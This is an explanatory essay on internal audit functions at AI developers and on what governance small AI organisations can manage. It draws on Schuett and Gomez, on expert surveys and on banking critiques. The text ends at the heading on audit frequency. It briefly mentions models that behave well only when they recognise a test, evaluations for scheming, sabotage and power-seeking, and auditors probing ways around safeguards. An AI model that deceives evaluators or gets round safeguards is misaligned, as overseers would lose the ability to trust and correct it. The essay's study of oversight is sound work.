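# Internal audit at AI developers, and what governance small organisations can manage

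## What internal audit is and what makes an AI developer small

Internal audit is the part of an organisation that checks whether the rest of it manages risk properly, and reports what it finds to the board of directors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) traces the discipline to the 1930s and describes it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public institutions. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, sets the discipline's rules. The current edition, *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), took effect in January 2025.

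AI companies are a newer case. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that organisations building general-purpose models at or near the state of the art should have such a function, and saw no public sign that the leading ones did. This raises the questions of whether organisations that build AI systems should have an internal audit function at all, and what a developer with twelve or forty employees can manage instead. The second question is hard because a developer with few staff tends to have little capacity to audit, but its AI systems could still do serious harm.

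### One model, three lines

Before a company sells access to a new language model it has trained, its safety team might test whether the model can help someone break into computer networks. If the score is below the level at which the company's own policy calls for extra safeguards, the directors might receive a one-page summary that rates the risk as low. They then have to decide how far to trust that rating.

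The usual scheme for deciding who is accountable to the board is the Three Lines Model, which the IIA (2020) published as a revision of the older "three lines of defense" and updated in September 2024. The first line is the people who make and run the product. At an AI developer these are the engineers, who remain responsible for the model's risks throughout. The second line, the safety team, helps the first manage risk and also challenges it. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of both and answers to the board. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) assigns the roles in an AI organisation the same way, and Schuett wrote in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) that the third line's members "supervise the supervisors". Outside auditors and regulators can add further checks. The lines are roles rather than departments, as the IIA points out, and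 all of them operate at once.

The safety team's word is not enough because the team is part of management and advises on the decisions it monitors. The IIA holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", even where the head of risk has a direct line to the board. In the example, the safety lead has worked beside the engineers for months and answers to a chief executive who wants to launch. The test may still be sound, but the people who ran it are badly placed to vouch for it.

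So the board sends in internal audit. Auditors call a single assignment an engagement, and each has its own objective, scope, staff and report. They would not necessarily rerun the tests. Schuett gives several reasons why a developer's model evaluations might mislead, and each suggests something for the auditors to check. The team may never have tested for some capability, so the auditors ask how it chose its tests. Developers who are keen to ship may interpret an awkward result charitably, so the auditors sit in on the discussion of results and question the team's interpretation. It is often unclear how well laboratory scores reflect real-world behaviour, so the auditors might try to predict later evaluation results from earlier ones and check how accurate the predictions are. They could also bring in a red team, people whose job is to attack the model, to find out whether the first two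 lines missed anything.

An internal audit gives the board assurance, which is an evidence-backed statement, from someone independent of the work, that a control or process is effective. The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) ties the term to "established criteria", which make the statement specific enough to check. "The safety testing is good" is too vague to give assurance, but an auditor can check, and get wrong, a statement such as "The team ran every test that company policy lists, on the version of the model that customers will use". If the facts fall short of the criteria, for example because the team tested an older version of the model, the auditor records a finding. The level of assurance can be "limited" or "reasonable", depending on what work the auditors did and how much.

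The chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, delivers the report to the audit committee, a group of directors who handle such matters for the full board. Directors who are not also executives work part-time and know mostly what the executives tell them, which, as Schuett notes, may be what the directors want to hear. In his account, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer. In the running example, the safety lead has reported a low risk. The chief audit executive might add that nobody tested the model with hacking tools attached, so the "low" rating applies to fewer situations than the summary implied. Others still decide whether to launch.

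Under the IIA's model, internal audit's independence depends on both the board and the auditors. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves and funds the audit plan, and can meet the chief audit executive without managers present. The auditors take no management decisions and do not give assurance on anything they were recently responsible for. If an auditor helped the safety team design its network test in the spring, she cannot certify the test in the autumn. A company of thousands can give the engagement to another auditor, but a company of a dozen may not have one.

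### Two other things called audits

The phrase "internal audit" also has a looser meaning, which is common in the AI literature. Schuett explains that outside corporate governance, people often use it for any audit that an organisation's own staff carry out. "In-house audit" is a better name for that. If two engineers spend a week checking a hiring model for bias before release, they have done an in-house audit, possibly an excellent one. But they examined a model, whereas an internal audit function would examine how the company handles risk. They may also have reported to the product's manager, and nothing guarantees that they were independent. A company that advertises "internal audits" of its models could mean either kind.

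External audit is carried out by a body outside the organisation, such as the accounting firm that signs off a company's financial statements. In AI, the nearest equivalents are specialist evaluators. Gomez and colleagues name three whose assessments developers have commissioned: METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities; Apollo Research, which has tested for scheming and deception; and Irregular, which assesses offensive hacking skills. The line between external and internal audit is not always clear. METR regards itself as a research organisation, not an auditor. Schuett still counts it as an external auditor, but notes that it would be an internal one under a rival classification based on whether the auditor and company have a contract.

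These evaluators mostly answer narrow questions about particular models and safeguards. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covers the rest of the organisation, including who can override a safety decision, whether staff follow the company's safety framework, and what happens with a powerful model that only employees use. A model could pass every capability test even if its developer would not notice a thief copying its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

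A company can buy in its internal audit function, which matters a good deal for small organisations. Outsourcing means that an outside provider does most or all of the work. Co-sourcing means that an internal audit lead keeps control of the plan and outside specialists do part of the work. Both still count as internal audit, which depends much less on who employs the auditors than on whose board they answer to. The auditors work to a plan that the company's board has approved and report to that board on whatever risks matter most. The function can also be one person rather than a department, since the IIA's current definition includes "a professional individual".

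### Three ways to be small

People who talk about small AI developers can mean at least three things.

An AI developer can be small in headcount, revenue or the size of its models, and the measure lawmakers choose decides which companies a rule covers. Headcount is the most obvious measure and the most direct one for audit, because it limits who is available to check whom. Revenue limits what a company can pay for. Model size, measured by the computing power used or by what the models can do, is the measure that bears on harm. Schuett writes that more data and computing power make models better overall in a predictable way, but that particular abilities can appear suddenly and some of those may be dangerous. A developer can count computing power before anyone has tested the model. One threshold in the literature, also used in a 2023 White House executive order, is 10^26 arithmetic operations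 in training.

Measures of size can differ widely for the same company. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a research company that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded in 2024. In July 2026 it had no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026), in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？*, found 33 people on LinkedIn who gave SSI as their employer. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting site, put the staff at roughly 50. Neither figure is official. That same month the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and access to its newest systems, which together would raise SSI's computing power by an order of magnitude. SSI said this would take twelve months. Its co-founder Daniel Levy seemed to regard combining a small staff with a lot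 of computing power as central to the company's approach: "Deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer," he wrote, in a post that Dina quotes.

NVIDIA's announcement gives no starting figure, so the absolute size of SSI's computer is unknown. The capability of SSI's models is also unknown, because it had released none as of July and computing power is only a proxy for capability. That may change soon or have changed already, since Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in late August that a first model might be close. Still, SSI shows that forty-odd people with no sales can have the kind of resources that most people associate with very large companies.

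A developer can also have a capable model without much computing power. Schuett observes that others often reproduce or improve on a popular model within a year or two of its release, and that these are typically independent researchers without the means for extensive safety measures. A ten-person firm that sells a scheduling tool built on another company's model is small by headcount, revenue and computing power, but it gets a good deal of capability from its supplier. All of these organisations have few staff and little else in common, so "small developer" is most useful as a term for an organisation with few staff, as long as revenue and computing power are stated separately.

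### Fixed costs and scalable governance

Some duties are a heavier burden on developers with few staff. Suppose a rule requires every developer to write a risk policy, keep records against it and file an annual report, and this takes one person half a year regardless of the company's size. Economists call this a fixed cost. It would take up 5% of annual staff time at a company with 10 staff, 0.05% at one with 1,000, and between 1% and 1.5% at SSI, which has 33 to 50.

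Not every duty behaves like this. If the work grows in step with the number of models or customers, a small company simply has less of it. Internal audit has a bit of both. There is less to audit in a small company, but the function needs at least one competent person who stays out of the work under review, and a full-time chief audit executive would be a tenth of a ten-person firm. (Surveys of real audit departments give a better idea of what companies actually spend.)

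The calculation also measures only people's time, which is not always the scarce resource. SSI has raised $7 billion, by Globes' count, and could afford any audit firm, but it would struggle to find an auditor who understands the research, has not worked on it, and is allowed to see it. NVIDIA said it had "rare access" to SSI's "closely guarded research" before investing, and an auditor would need at least as much. A ten-person firm with little revenue may have few secrets to protect but no money for an audit.

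Scalable governance tries to address this by fitting the effort to an organisation's size and risk, and letting it grow with both. The Three Lines Model is already somewhat flexible. The IIA presents it as suitable for all organisations, allows one person to hold both first-line and second-line duties, and expects specialisation to increase as an organisation grows. At a ten-person developer, an engineer might build the model on most days and run the safety tests on Fridays. The third line can't be combined with the others in this way because it is defined by its independence from management, but a contractor who comes in for two weeks a year could fill the role.

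It is less clear whom the contractor would report to. The IIA's glossary defines "board" as a board of directors or something similar, but where an organisation has no such body, the word can refer to its head or senior management. In a start-up whose founders are the only directors, the auditor would still formally report to a board, but would mostly lose its independence because it would be reporting on the founders to the founders. A developer in that position might benefit more from one outside director than from any number of audit hours, because without one, nobody independent of the founders would receive the findings.

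The other half of the definition, growing with risk, is easier to overlook. Companies and lawmakers find it convenient to add duties as headcount rises, and headcount is a fair proxy for the damage most businesses could do, but not for a developer run on Levy's principle. If the developer's computer grows tenfold in a year while its staff stays at forty, a scheme based on headcount will require the same checks as the year before.

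## The argument that AI developers need internal audit

The most detailed case for internal audit at AI companies comes from Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) is about companies that openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A reworked version, published in *Risk Analysis* in October 2024, is about "frontier AI developers" instead. In both versions, Schuett has OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in mind and doesn't discuss companies of 15 people, so it takes some work to find out which parts of the argument apply to them.

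### What the board can't see for itself

The argument centres on what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal relies on an agent to do some work, the agent knows more about the work than the principal does, and the two don't want quite the same thing. At an AI developer, the principal is the board of directors, which is legally responsible for overseeing risk and can replace the chief executive. The agents are the executives who run research, product development and risk management, and who supply most of what the directors know. In the preprint, Schuett gives the example of a head of research who might play down a model's risks because releasing it would help their career. The head of research could do this without lying, simply by leaving one awkward test result out of a summary.

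Schuett proposes giving the board a second source of information that has no stake in the launch. This works only if the executives know things the board doesn't, and if the auditors are good enough to find them and independent enough to report them.

A made-up example shows how much could depend on whether auditors are independent of executives. Suppose a developer builds 100 models, of which ten are dangerous. The executives tell the board that five are dangerous and rate the other 95 as low-risk, so one in 19 of the low-risk ratings is wrong. Auditors who catch four of the five bad ratings would bring that down to one in 91. But if the executives persuade the auditors to drop their findings, one in 19 is still wrong while the board believes it is one in 91, so the directors ask fewer questions than they would have with no auditors.

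### What auditors might catch

In the 2024 article, Schuett gives three benefits. The first is that auditors could find risk management that doesn't work. By then OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published safety frameworks in which they committed to pause developing or releasing a model if their safeguards weren't adequate for its abilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, and Schuett worries that staff will treat the framework as a box-ticking exercise. Auditors could sit in on meetings, interview people and read documents. They might discover, for example, that the team only reviews the safeguards after marketing has announced the release date.

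Schuett also proposes that auditors look at security. He cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that frontier developers couldn't defend themselves against advanced cyberattackers, and suggests that auditors hire a red team to look for vulnerabilities. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is a harder problem. Most evaluations would miss this because they look at what a model does and not at why. Auditors with enough technical skill could test for deception directly, though this would be difficult for someone who trained on financial controls.

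The second benefit is a better-informed board. Schuett's cautionary example is OpenAI, where directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and several of them then had to resign after criticism from inside the company and a public outcry. According to press reports, which Schuett treats with caution, the directors felt that Altman had withheld important information and even lied to them. Schuett admits that it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed. It might not have changed much, because the directors had already stopped trusting Altman and lacked support rather than information. Audit findings might have helped them explain their decision to employees, if the auditors had examined the relevant issues.

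His more general point is better supported. OpenAI's next safety framework gave the board power to overrule senior management on certain decisions, and Anthropic's board has to approve changes to its own policy. Directors at these companies have been taking on technical decisions they can't make well from an executive's summary.

The third benefit is that internal auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett imagines an engineer who becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer can't go to management, and going to the press could spread dangerous information. Internal auditors are independent of management but still inside the company, so they could hear the details and take the case to the board. Schuett acknowledges that this isn't a typical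 job for internal auditors. The arrangement also helps only if the engineer trusts the auditors.

### The limits Schuett concedes

Schuett concedes different limits in the preprint and the article. Both mention friction and a shortage of suitable people. The preprint adds cost, thin evidence and the danger of treating audit as a complete solution, and the article adds only capture by management. Someone who reads only the article would miss his frankest admission, that the evidence is thin.

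Of the limits Schuett discusses, he responds most fully to friction. Auditors take up the time of executives and senior researchers, who may find them annoying or fear what they will uncover. They can also delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would probably have found flaws in some of the methods, which could have added weeks or months. He replies that the delay would have been good for society and perhaps for the company too, because rushed releases are expensive. Alphabet lost $100 billion, or 9% of its market value, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

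The first half of that reply is fair, but the Bard example is weak. Auditors of risk management probably wouldn't have caught a wrong answer in a demo. Executives would also need less persuading if delays reliably saved more money than they cost.

Capture is more damaging, because the argument rests on independence. Schuett accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. His conditions for good AI audits, adapted from a list for IT audits, include support from senior management, so auditors need the goodwill of the people they are supposed to be independent of. He answers that external auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards can complement internal audit. They can, but if outsiders have to make up for captured insiders, a company might reasonably ask why it shouldn't pay only for the outsiders.

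The best response to that is in the preprint, where Schuett points out that internal auditors work all year round, see material that a developer wouldn't show to outsiders, and pick up on norms and culture, while an external audit usually covers a single point in time. That is a good reason to have both. It doesn't solve the problem of capture, though, and working so closely with the staff may contribute to it.

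Few candidates know both AI and auditing. A developer can hire auditors and teach them about AI, or hire AI governance specialists and teach them to audit, and Schuett recommends a mix. Auditors from other industries are used to worrying about lawsuits and bad publicity, and may not appreciate how much larger the stakes are in AI. The governance specialists may not learn auditing quickly enough or understand what is politically feasible inside a company. Schuett says he has no recommendations for how to find a chief audit executive with all the right qualities. In the article he adds that AI tools could help the auditors, although a developer that used its own model to audit itself would have to check the model too. He also wrote in 2024 that audit methodologies for frontier AI did not yet exist, and that new ones might quickly go out of date.

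In the preprint, he expects the benefits to exceed the costs in most cases, partly because cheap options exist. A company could ask one or two employees to review its risk management part-time, which would cost orders of magnitude less than an experienced chief audit executive and a large team of certified auditors. This could be useful, but it would not be the independent function he argues for. The reviewers would depend on the people they reviewed for pay and promotion, so their reports would not give the board the check it needs on those people.

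The biggest gap in the argument is the lack of direct evidence. In the preprint, Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to better financial performance, lower perceived risk, stronger controls and less fraud, but he notes that none of these findings corresponds to the benefits he claims for AI developers, which he calls "somewhat speculative". In the article, he cites much the same research without this warning and concludes that the limits are "not enough to outweigh the benefits". Nobody has measured those benefits at an AI developer, so his conclusion is a judgement call. It seems reasonable for a company like OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which could easily afford a few auditors and where one missed flaw could matter a great deal.

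Schuett is too quick to dismiss the danger that internal audit might feel like such an improvement that people relax. He doubts this would be a major issue, since nobody at these companies would think of internal audit as a silver bullet. But in the example of the 100 models, the danger arises even if the board trusts its auditors only somewhat more than they deserve.

### What 51 experts agreed to

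To show that the idea has support, Schuett cites a survey in the preprint in which 86% of experts agreed that AGI labs should have an internal audit team. He was the lead author of that survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). Of the 92 people invited, 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Of the respondents, 25 worked at AGI labs (a group that here included Microsoft and Meta), 13 in academia and 13 at think tanks or nonprofits, with some people in more than one group. None reported working in government.

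The respondents rated 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, from "strongly disagree" (-2) to "strongly agree" (2). The statement on internal audit referred specifically to the independent function, not to just any in-house audit. Twenty-six people strongly agreed, 18 somewhat agreed, four were neutral and three disagreed.

Internal audit had less support than most of the survey's other statements. It ranked 36th of 50 by mean score, with 1.29, and the average statement got 85% agreement. Third-party audits of models scored 1.80, and 43 of the 51 respondents strongly agreed with them. Lab employees agreed more than academics and civil society with the statements as a whole, but less with the one on internal audit, where their mean was 1.12, against 1.55 for the other two groups together. This may be because the auditors would be checking their work, but the difference wasn't statistically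 significant and may be noise.

A poll like this can show whether people who know the field find an idea reasonable in principle, but not whether it works, and no AGI lab appeared to have tried internal audit. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their list of experts probably leaned towards people they already knew, that those who replied may have differed from those who didn't, and that nobody had to give reasons. The statements were also abstract. No respondent had to choose between internal audit and some other use of the money, or say how long a delay would be acceptable. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per statement. In the 2024 article, Schuett mentions the survey as related work but doesn't repeat the 86% figure.

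A later survey provides even less evidence. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination to complete a questionnaire. Of the 76 who did, only about six worked in industry. The questionnaire combined internal audit teams, board risk committees, chief risk officers, ethics boards and rules that require several people to authorise a decision into one item called "risk-focused governance structures". Between 59% and 79% of respondents agreed that these measures together would effectively reduce risk, depending on the kind of risk, but the survey didn't measure support for internal audit separately.

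Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. These assumptions rule out capture and most of the other limits. Even so, several respondents were sceptical in their comments. Some mentioned a false sense of security, and one recalled that financial firms had often gamed structures like these. As in the 2023 survey, respondents rated outside checks somewhat higher. Between 62% and 87% thought that third-party audits of models before release would be effective.

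### Objections from banking and accounting

Schuett takes the role of internal audit from the Three Lines Model, which is particularly popular in finance but has a mixed record there. Mabwe, Ring and Webb, who studied UK financial institutions, observe that corporate scandals kept exposing weak governance of operational risk after the financial crisis, even though the three lines had become standard.

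Some critics want more than three lines. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, proposed a fourth. RENFORCE Blog (2016) explains that three lines don't capture how much internal and external controllers need to cooperate, so supervisors and external auditors should become part of the system of control. Tim Leech and Lauren Hanlon, whom Schuett also cites, instead proposed five "lines of assurance" in 2016. Their model counts the chief executive and the board as lines, not just as recipients of the auditors' reports.

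Defenders of the model tend to blame firms for disappointing results. Oliver Wyman's *Whose Line Is It Anyway?* (2015), a consultancy report, attributes these results to half-hearted adoption. *The three lines of defence*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, describes how banks including HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander revised their frameworks, sometimes by adding intermediate lines. A risk manager at a large US bank thought the industry was about 80% of the way to a mature model, up from 30% three or four years earlier.

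This defence has some merit, but attributing every failure to poor implementation makes it hard to test. And if large banks with long experience of auditing needed years of revisions, an AI developer shouldn't expect to get the model right at the first attempt. Schuett defends the model by quoting two finance scholars who consider it the most carefully articulated risk management system so far, but that concerns how clear the model is rather than how well it works.

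He still comes close to accepting Arndorfer and Minto's proposal. He wants developers to coordinate internal auditors with outside evaluators, and he calls for regulation because developers shouldn't "grade their own homework". In practice, combining internal audit with outside evaluators and a regulator creates a system with four lines. Gomez and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has since required signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about their risk management.

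Michael Power, an accounting scholar, raised a more basic objection in *The Audit Society* (1997), where he argued that auditing can turn into a ritual that produces comfort. Auditors check whether an organisation has a system of controls, the organisation builds the kind of system that auditors can check, and nobody learns much about the underlying work. Schuett cites Power in a footnote for the worry that an organisation may gain legitimacy from the appearance of an audit, whatever its substance, and accepts that this might be true of internal audit too.

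It seems quite likely to be true at AI developers, because without settled methods, the easiest thing for an auditor to check is whether staff followed the company's own policy, even if the policy is poor. Some of the advantages Schuett lists are also about appearances. In the preprint he includes a fourth benefit, signalling responsibility, and suggests that executives who follow best practice may be able to show that they haven't violated their duty of care. In both versions he predicts that the first company to set up an internal audit function would get most of the good publicity. This doesn't seem to have persuaded many companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives seven of twelve developers a score of zero for internal audit in their published frameworks.

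One reply to Power is that internal auditors report to the board and not to the public, so their findings are of little use for publicity. Another is that some of the methods Schuett suggests are hard to perform as a ritual, such as asking an engineer to break a policy to see whether anyone notices. A board that wants to know whether its own audits are a ritual could ask its auditors for the most recent finding that delayed a launch or changed a safeguard.

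### Fifteen people and 1,500

Suppose there are two developers, one with 1,500 staff and one with 15.

At the larger company, Schuett's argument works much as he intends. An engineer's worrying result passes through a team lead, a department head, the head of research and the chief executive before it reaches the board. If each of those four managers passes on nine in ten worrying results, about a third never reach the board, even if nobody behaves badly. An auditor can go straight to the engineer. The starting team that Schuett suggests for most labs, a chief audit executive and two full-time staff, would be 0.2% of the company's workforce.

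Suppose the smaller company's only directors are its three founders, who all work on the model. They saw the worrying result when the engineer did, and perhaps one of them ran the test. The principals and the agents are the same people, so there is no gap between them for an auditor to close. Schuett's starting team would also be a fifth of the workforce.

Founders can fool themselves, however, and Schuett points out that researchers may play down worrying results without realising it. An outsider could help with that, though more by giving a second opinion than by supplying information. An investor who joins the board and attends four meetings a year would also know less than the founders, but in a company this small she could probably learn most of what she was missing by spending a few days in the office. The whistleblowing argument is the weakest here, because any complaint about the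 founders would end up with them, and they could easily guess who made it.

What either company builds hasn't mattered so far, but it matters a great deal for harm to outsiders, which is Schuett's main concern. He writes in the preprint that he is less interested in a company's own losses than in severe effects on large groups of people and on society. But internal auditors give information to a board, and that information protects the public only if the board acts on it.

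In the example of the 100 models, the board still has to decide whether to release the five dangerous ones that the executives reported truthfully. If most of the damage would fall on people who aren't shareholders, staff or customers, the directors might knowingly accept a risk that the public would refuse. Economists call this an externality, and better internal reporting doesn't remove it. Some developers have tried to make their boards consider wider interests. When Schuett wrote the article, a nonprofit governed OpenAI and a trust had the power to elect some of Anthropic's directors, but an ordinary start-up has no such arrangement.

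The danger an AI developer poses to outsiders depends on what its system can do. Suppose one company has 15 employees and another has 1,500. If they sell scheduling assistants, the larger company has the usual corporate reasons for internal audit and the smaller one can do without it. But if each trains a model that could help someone attack a power grid, the danger to the public is about the same, because a stolen copy of either model would be equally useful to the thief. The danger may even be greater at the smaller company, which has fewer people to guard the model and monitor how customers use it.

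A 15-person developer of a dangerous model therefore badly needs someone to check on its directors, though it hardly needs anyone to inform them. Such a company may need external audit and supervision, the fourth line that Arndorfer and Minto wanted to add for banks, before it needs internal audit, the third line.

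## Designs for an internal audit team at an AI developer

In his 2024 article, Schuett argued for an internal audit function but did not explain how a developer would set one up or what the auditors would do day to day. His 2023 preprint contains a blueprint, and Gomez and colleagues compared the main design choices in December 2025. Both proposals are meant for large developers, and neither draws on a working example at an AI company.

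A 2020 design describes an in-house audit of a single product, which is what people in AI often mean by "internal audit". Comparing it with the later proposals shows what they add.

### Auditing one product

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way for a company to check an AI product against the company's own ethical principles before launch. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. The process is called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The paper illustrates it with an invented consultancy that has two clients, one who wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and one who wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

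In the scoping stage, the auditors do little work on the system itself. They ask who it could affect and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. Next they record who built each part, interview the engineers and start a list of ways the product could fail, a technique from safety engineering. A false alarm from the screening tool could break up a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The photo booth's risks seem smaller, but it might not respond to autistic people, or to people from cultures where nobody smiles for photographs.

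The auditors then collect the documents that the engineers should have written during development. For the booth, these show that only 22% of the faces in the training data are of people over 46. In testing, the auditors try to make the product fail in the ways they listed, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity. Finally, they agree on a plan with the engineers. The booth can go ahead if the team retrains the model on more varied faces and leaves the smile trigger off by default. The consultancy might have to delay or cancel the screening tool.

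A company could learn a lot from this process, but the process isn't an internal audit function. The auditors present their findings to the company's leadership and product teams, and a board plays no part. They also help write the plan for fixing the product, and sometimes the missing documents, so the IIA's rules would bar them from giving assurance on either soon afterwards. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest" with the people they audit.

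They also leave open how a company should choose which systems to audit, though that choice is a large part of an internal audit function's job.

### The charter and the people

Schuett proposes that a developer begin with a charter, a document that defines the audit team's responsibilities, scope, authority and reporting lines. The scope should cover all of the company's risk management, and the team should spend most of its effort on the most severe risks. A charter that let the auditors examine misuse by customers but not security would be too narrow.

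The auditors' authority is mostly about access. They need to read documents, sit in on meetings and talk to people, including about models that the company hasn't released. If a research lead refuses, the auditors can't compel access, but they can tell the board, which can take it up with management. The charter also states that the auditors report to the board. Senior managers hear the findings but can't interfere.

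Auditing experience and a willingness to have difficult conversations may matter more in a chief audit executive than deep knowledge of AI. The auditors do need to know how developers build and release models. None of them should have another role in the company, which rules out the part-time reviewers that Schuett mentions elsewhere as a cheap option.

Schuett suggests reviewing the audit team's own work internally every year and externally every two to three years, with the results going to the board. The IIA requires an external assessment only once every five years, according to IIA Netherlands' *Scaling Guidelines, based on GIAS*, but the shorter interval makes sense while audit methods for AI are still new. Schuett worked from the IIA's 2017 standards, so a developer that follows his blueprint today would also need the IIA's *Two Way Mapping*, which matches the old requirements to the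 current ones.

### The four steps of an engagement

An engagement begins with planning. The chief audit executive sets an objective, which can be narrow, such as measuring a false positive rate, or open-ended, such as finding as many flaws as possible. The scope might be one policy, one model or one type of risk. The plan also covers staff, time and any budget for outside help, such as a red team.

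The auditors then find out how the company's rules require people to manage a risk, and what those people actually do. For example, the policy might require a second evaluator to confirm every result, but the evaluators might skip this when a deadline is close. Documents alone wouldn't reveal that, so the auditors also attend meetings and interview junior and senior engineers.

The third step is the assessment. Suppose the risk is that a model helps someone attack a computer network. Schuett lists four ways the safety team could go wrong. It might miss the risk, misjudge its likelihood or severity, accept too much risk, or fail to reduce it. The auditors look for the cause as well as the error, because a team that lacks time needs a different remedy from one that lacks the power to enforce its policy. They might redo a risk calculation from scratch, or work out how they would get around a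 safeguard.

The audit ends with a report, which can be an email. It gives the objective, the scope, the main findings and recommendations or an overall opinion. Schuett wants auditors to also report what works and point out unnecessary safety practices. This seems shrewd, since engineers might resent auditors less if an audit occasionally removed a requirement. A chief audit executive who thinks senior managers have accepted an unacceptable risk discusses it with them first and must go to the board if that fails.

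Schuett warns that real engagements are messier than this. The steps overlap, and several engagements usually run at once.

### How much three people can audit

Schuett proposes a starting team of a chief audit executive and two full-time staff, growing to three to five people over two years. Each engagement would ideally have at least two people and might last two to four weeks.

If each auditor works 46 weeks a year, the starting team of two has 92 person-weeks. An engagement takes two people two to four weeks, or four to eight person-weeks, so the team could complete at most 23 two-week engagements or 11 four-week ones a year. A team of five could complete at most 57 or 28.

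This calculation assumes that the auditors do nothing but audits. They also have to plan the year, check whether managers fixed the problems from earlier audits, respond to emergencies, train, and wait for replies. If this took 40% of their time, the starting team would manage between 6 and 13 engagements. The calculation also leaves out the time of engineers, who have to give interviews and find documents for each engagement.

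Schuett may also be optimistic about how long an audit takes. In a sample audit plan, Gomez and colleagues allow 100 days for an audit of dangerous-capability tests, 100 for safety classifiers (filters that block harmful outputs) and 80 for incident response. They don't specify whether these are person-days, but if they are, each audit would take two to five times as long as Schuett's estimate of 20 to 40. Two auditors could then complete four or five audits a year if they did no other work. Neither estimate is based on experience at an AI developer.

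The difference matters because there is a lot to audit. For the single risk that outsiders use a model for a catastrophic cyberattack, Gomez and colleagues list five areas an auditor might examine: the capability tests, the classifiers, monitoring after release, incident response and the decision to release. The starting team would do four or five audits a year, so this one risk would take up all of its time. Their sample list has four other risks, although audits of some areas, such as incident response, would count towards several of them.

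### What to audit

Gomez and colleagues divide possible audits into three levels. A model-level audit examines the model's behaviour and abilities, for example whether a classifier still blocks harmful requests when someone tries hard to fool it. This is the most direct way to learn about the danger, but it is expensive, needs scarce specialists and can delay a release. The results also go out of date quickly, because people keep inventing new attacks.

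A system-level audit covers what surrounds the model, such as access controls, logging and the people who respond to incidents. Ordinary IT auditors already know how to do much of this, and the findings last longer. The board can learn from them whether the company would notice a successful attack on its safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed.

At the governance level, auditors ask who can approve a release, who can stop it and what information they have. This costs the least and disrupts engineers the least, since it mostly involves interviews and documents. But it can badly mislead a board. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but failed to patch a known vulnerability that attackers then exploited.

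A developer could combine all three, which Gomez and colleagues expect to give the most durable assurance and to cost the most. A small team would probably have to start with governance and systems, and rely on outside evaluators for the model. This division is reasonable as long as someone checks that the evaluators tested the right things.

### Who should do the work

An in-house team knows the company and works inside its security perimeter, but outsiders may doubt its independence. An outside provider can start sooner, has established methods and looks more independent, though it may have a conflict of interest if it also sells the company consultancy or software. It also knows less about the technology and needs access to the company's secrets despite being outside the company.

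Gomez and colleagues prefer co-sourcing, with outside specialists working under an internal chief audit executive. They rate each arrangement on four kinds of risk or difficulty, where "low" is best:

| Arrangement | Independence and credibility | Expertise | Information security | Cost and flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Co-sourced | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
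| Outsourced | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

Co-sourcing is best or joint best in every column except information security. It is still better than outsourcing there, because the chief audit executive can keep the most sensitive material away from the outside specialists. Developers can also change arrangements over time, as the British bank Monzo did.

These ratings are the judgements of five people who read the literature. Nobody has compared the three arrangements at AI developers. Scoring low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3 is one way to test how much the conclusion depends on the ratings. Co-sourcing then gets 5 points, in-house 7 and outsourcing 8, where lower is better. In-house would overtake co-sourcing only if information security counted for more than three times as much as each of the other columns, which could be reasonable for a company that worries about foreign spies stealing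 its model. The table also has no column for coordination, which Gomez and colleagues describe as the main drawback of co-sourcing. Someone has to settle who is responsible for each finding and who follows it up.

The security argument also has a weakness. Gomez and colleagues' example of well-protected access is METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and didn't inspect most of the sensitive evidence itself. This keeps secrets safe, but the more outsiders depend on insiders' answers, the less valuable their independence is, and a board that sees METR's name on a report could easily overlook that dependence.

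### How often to audit

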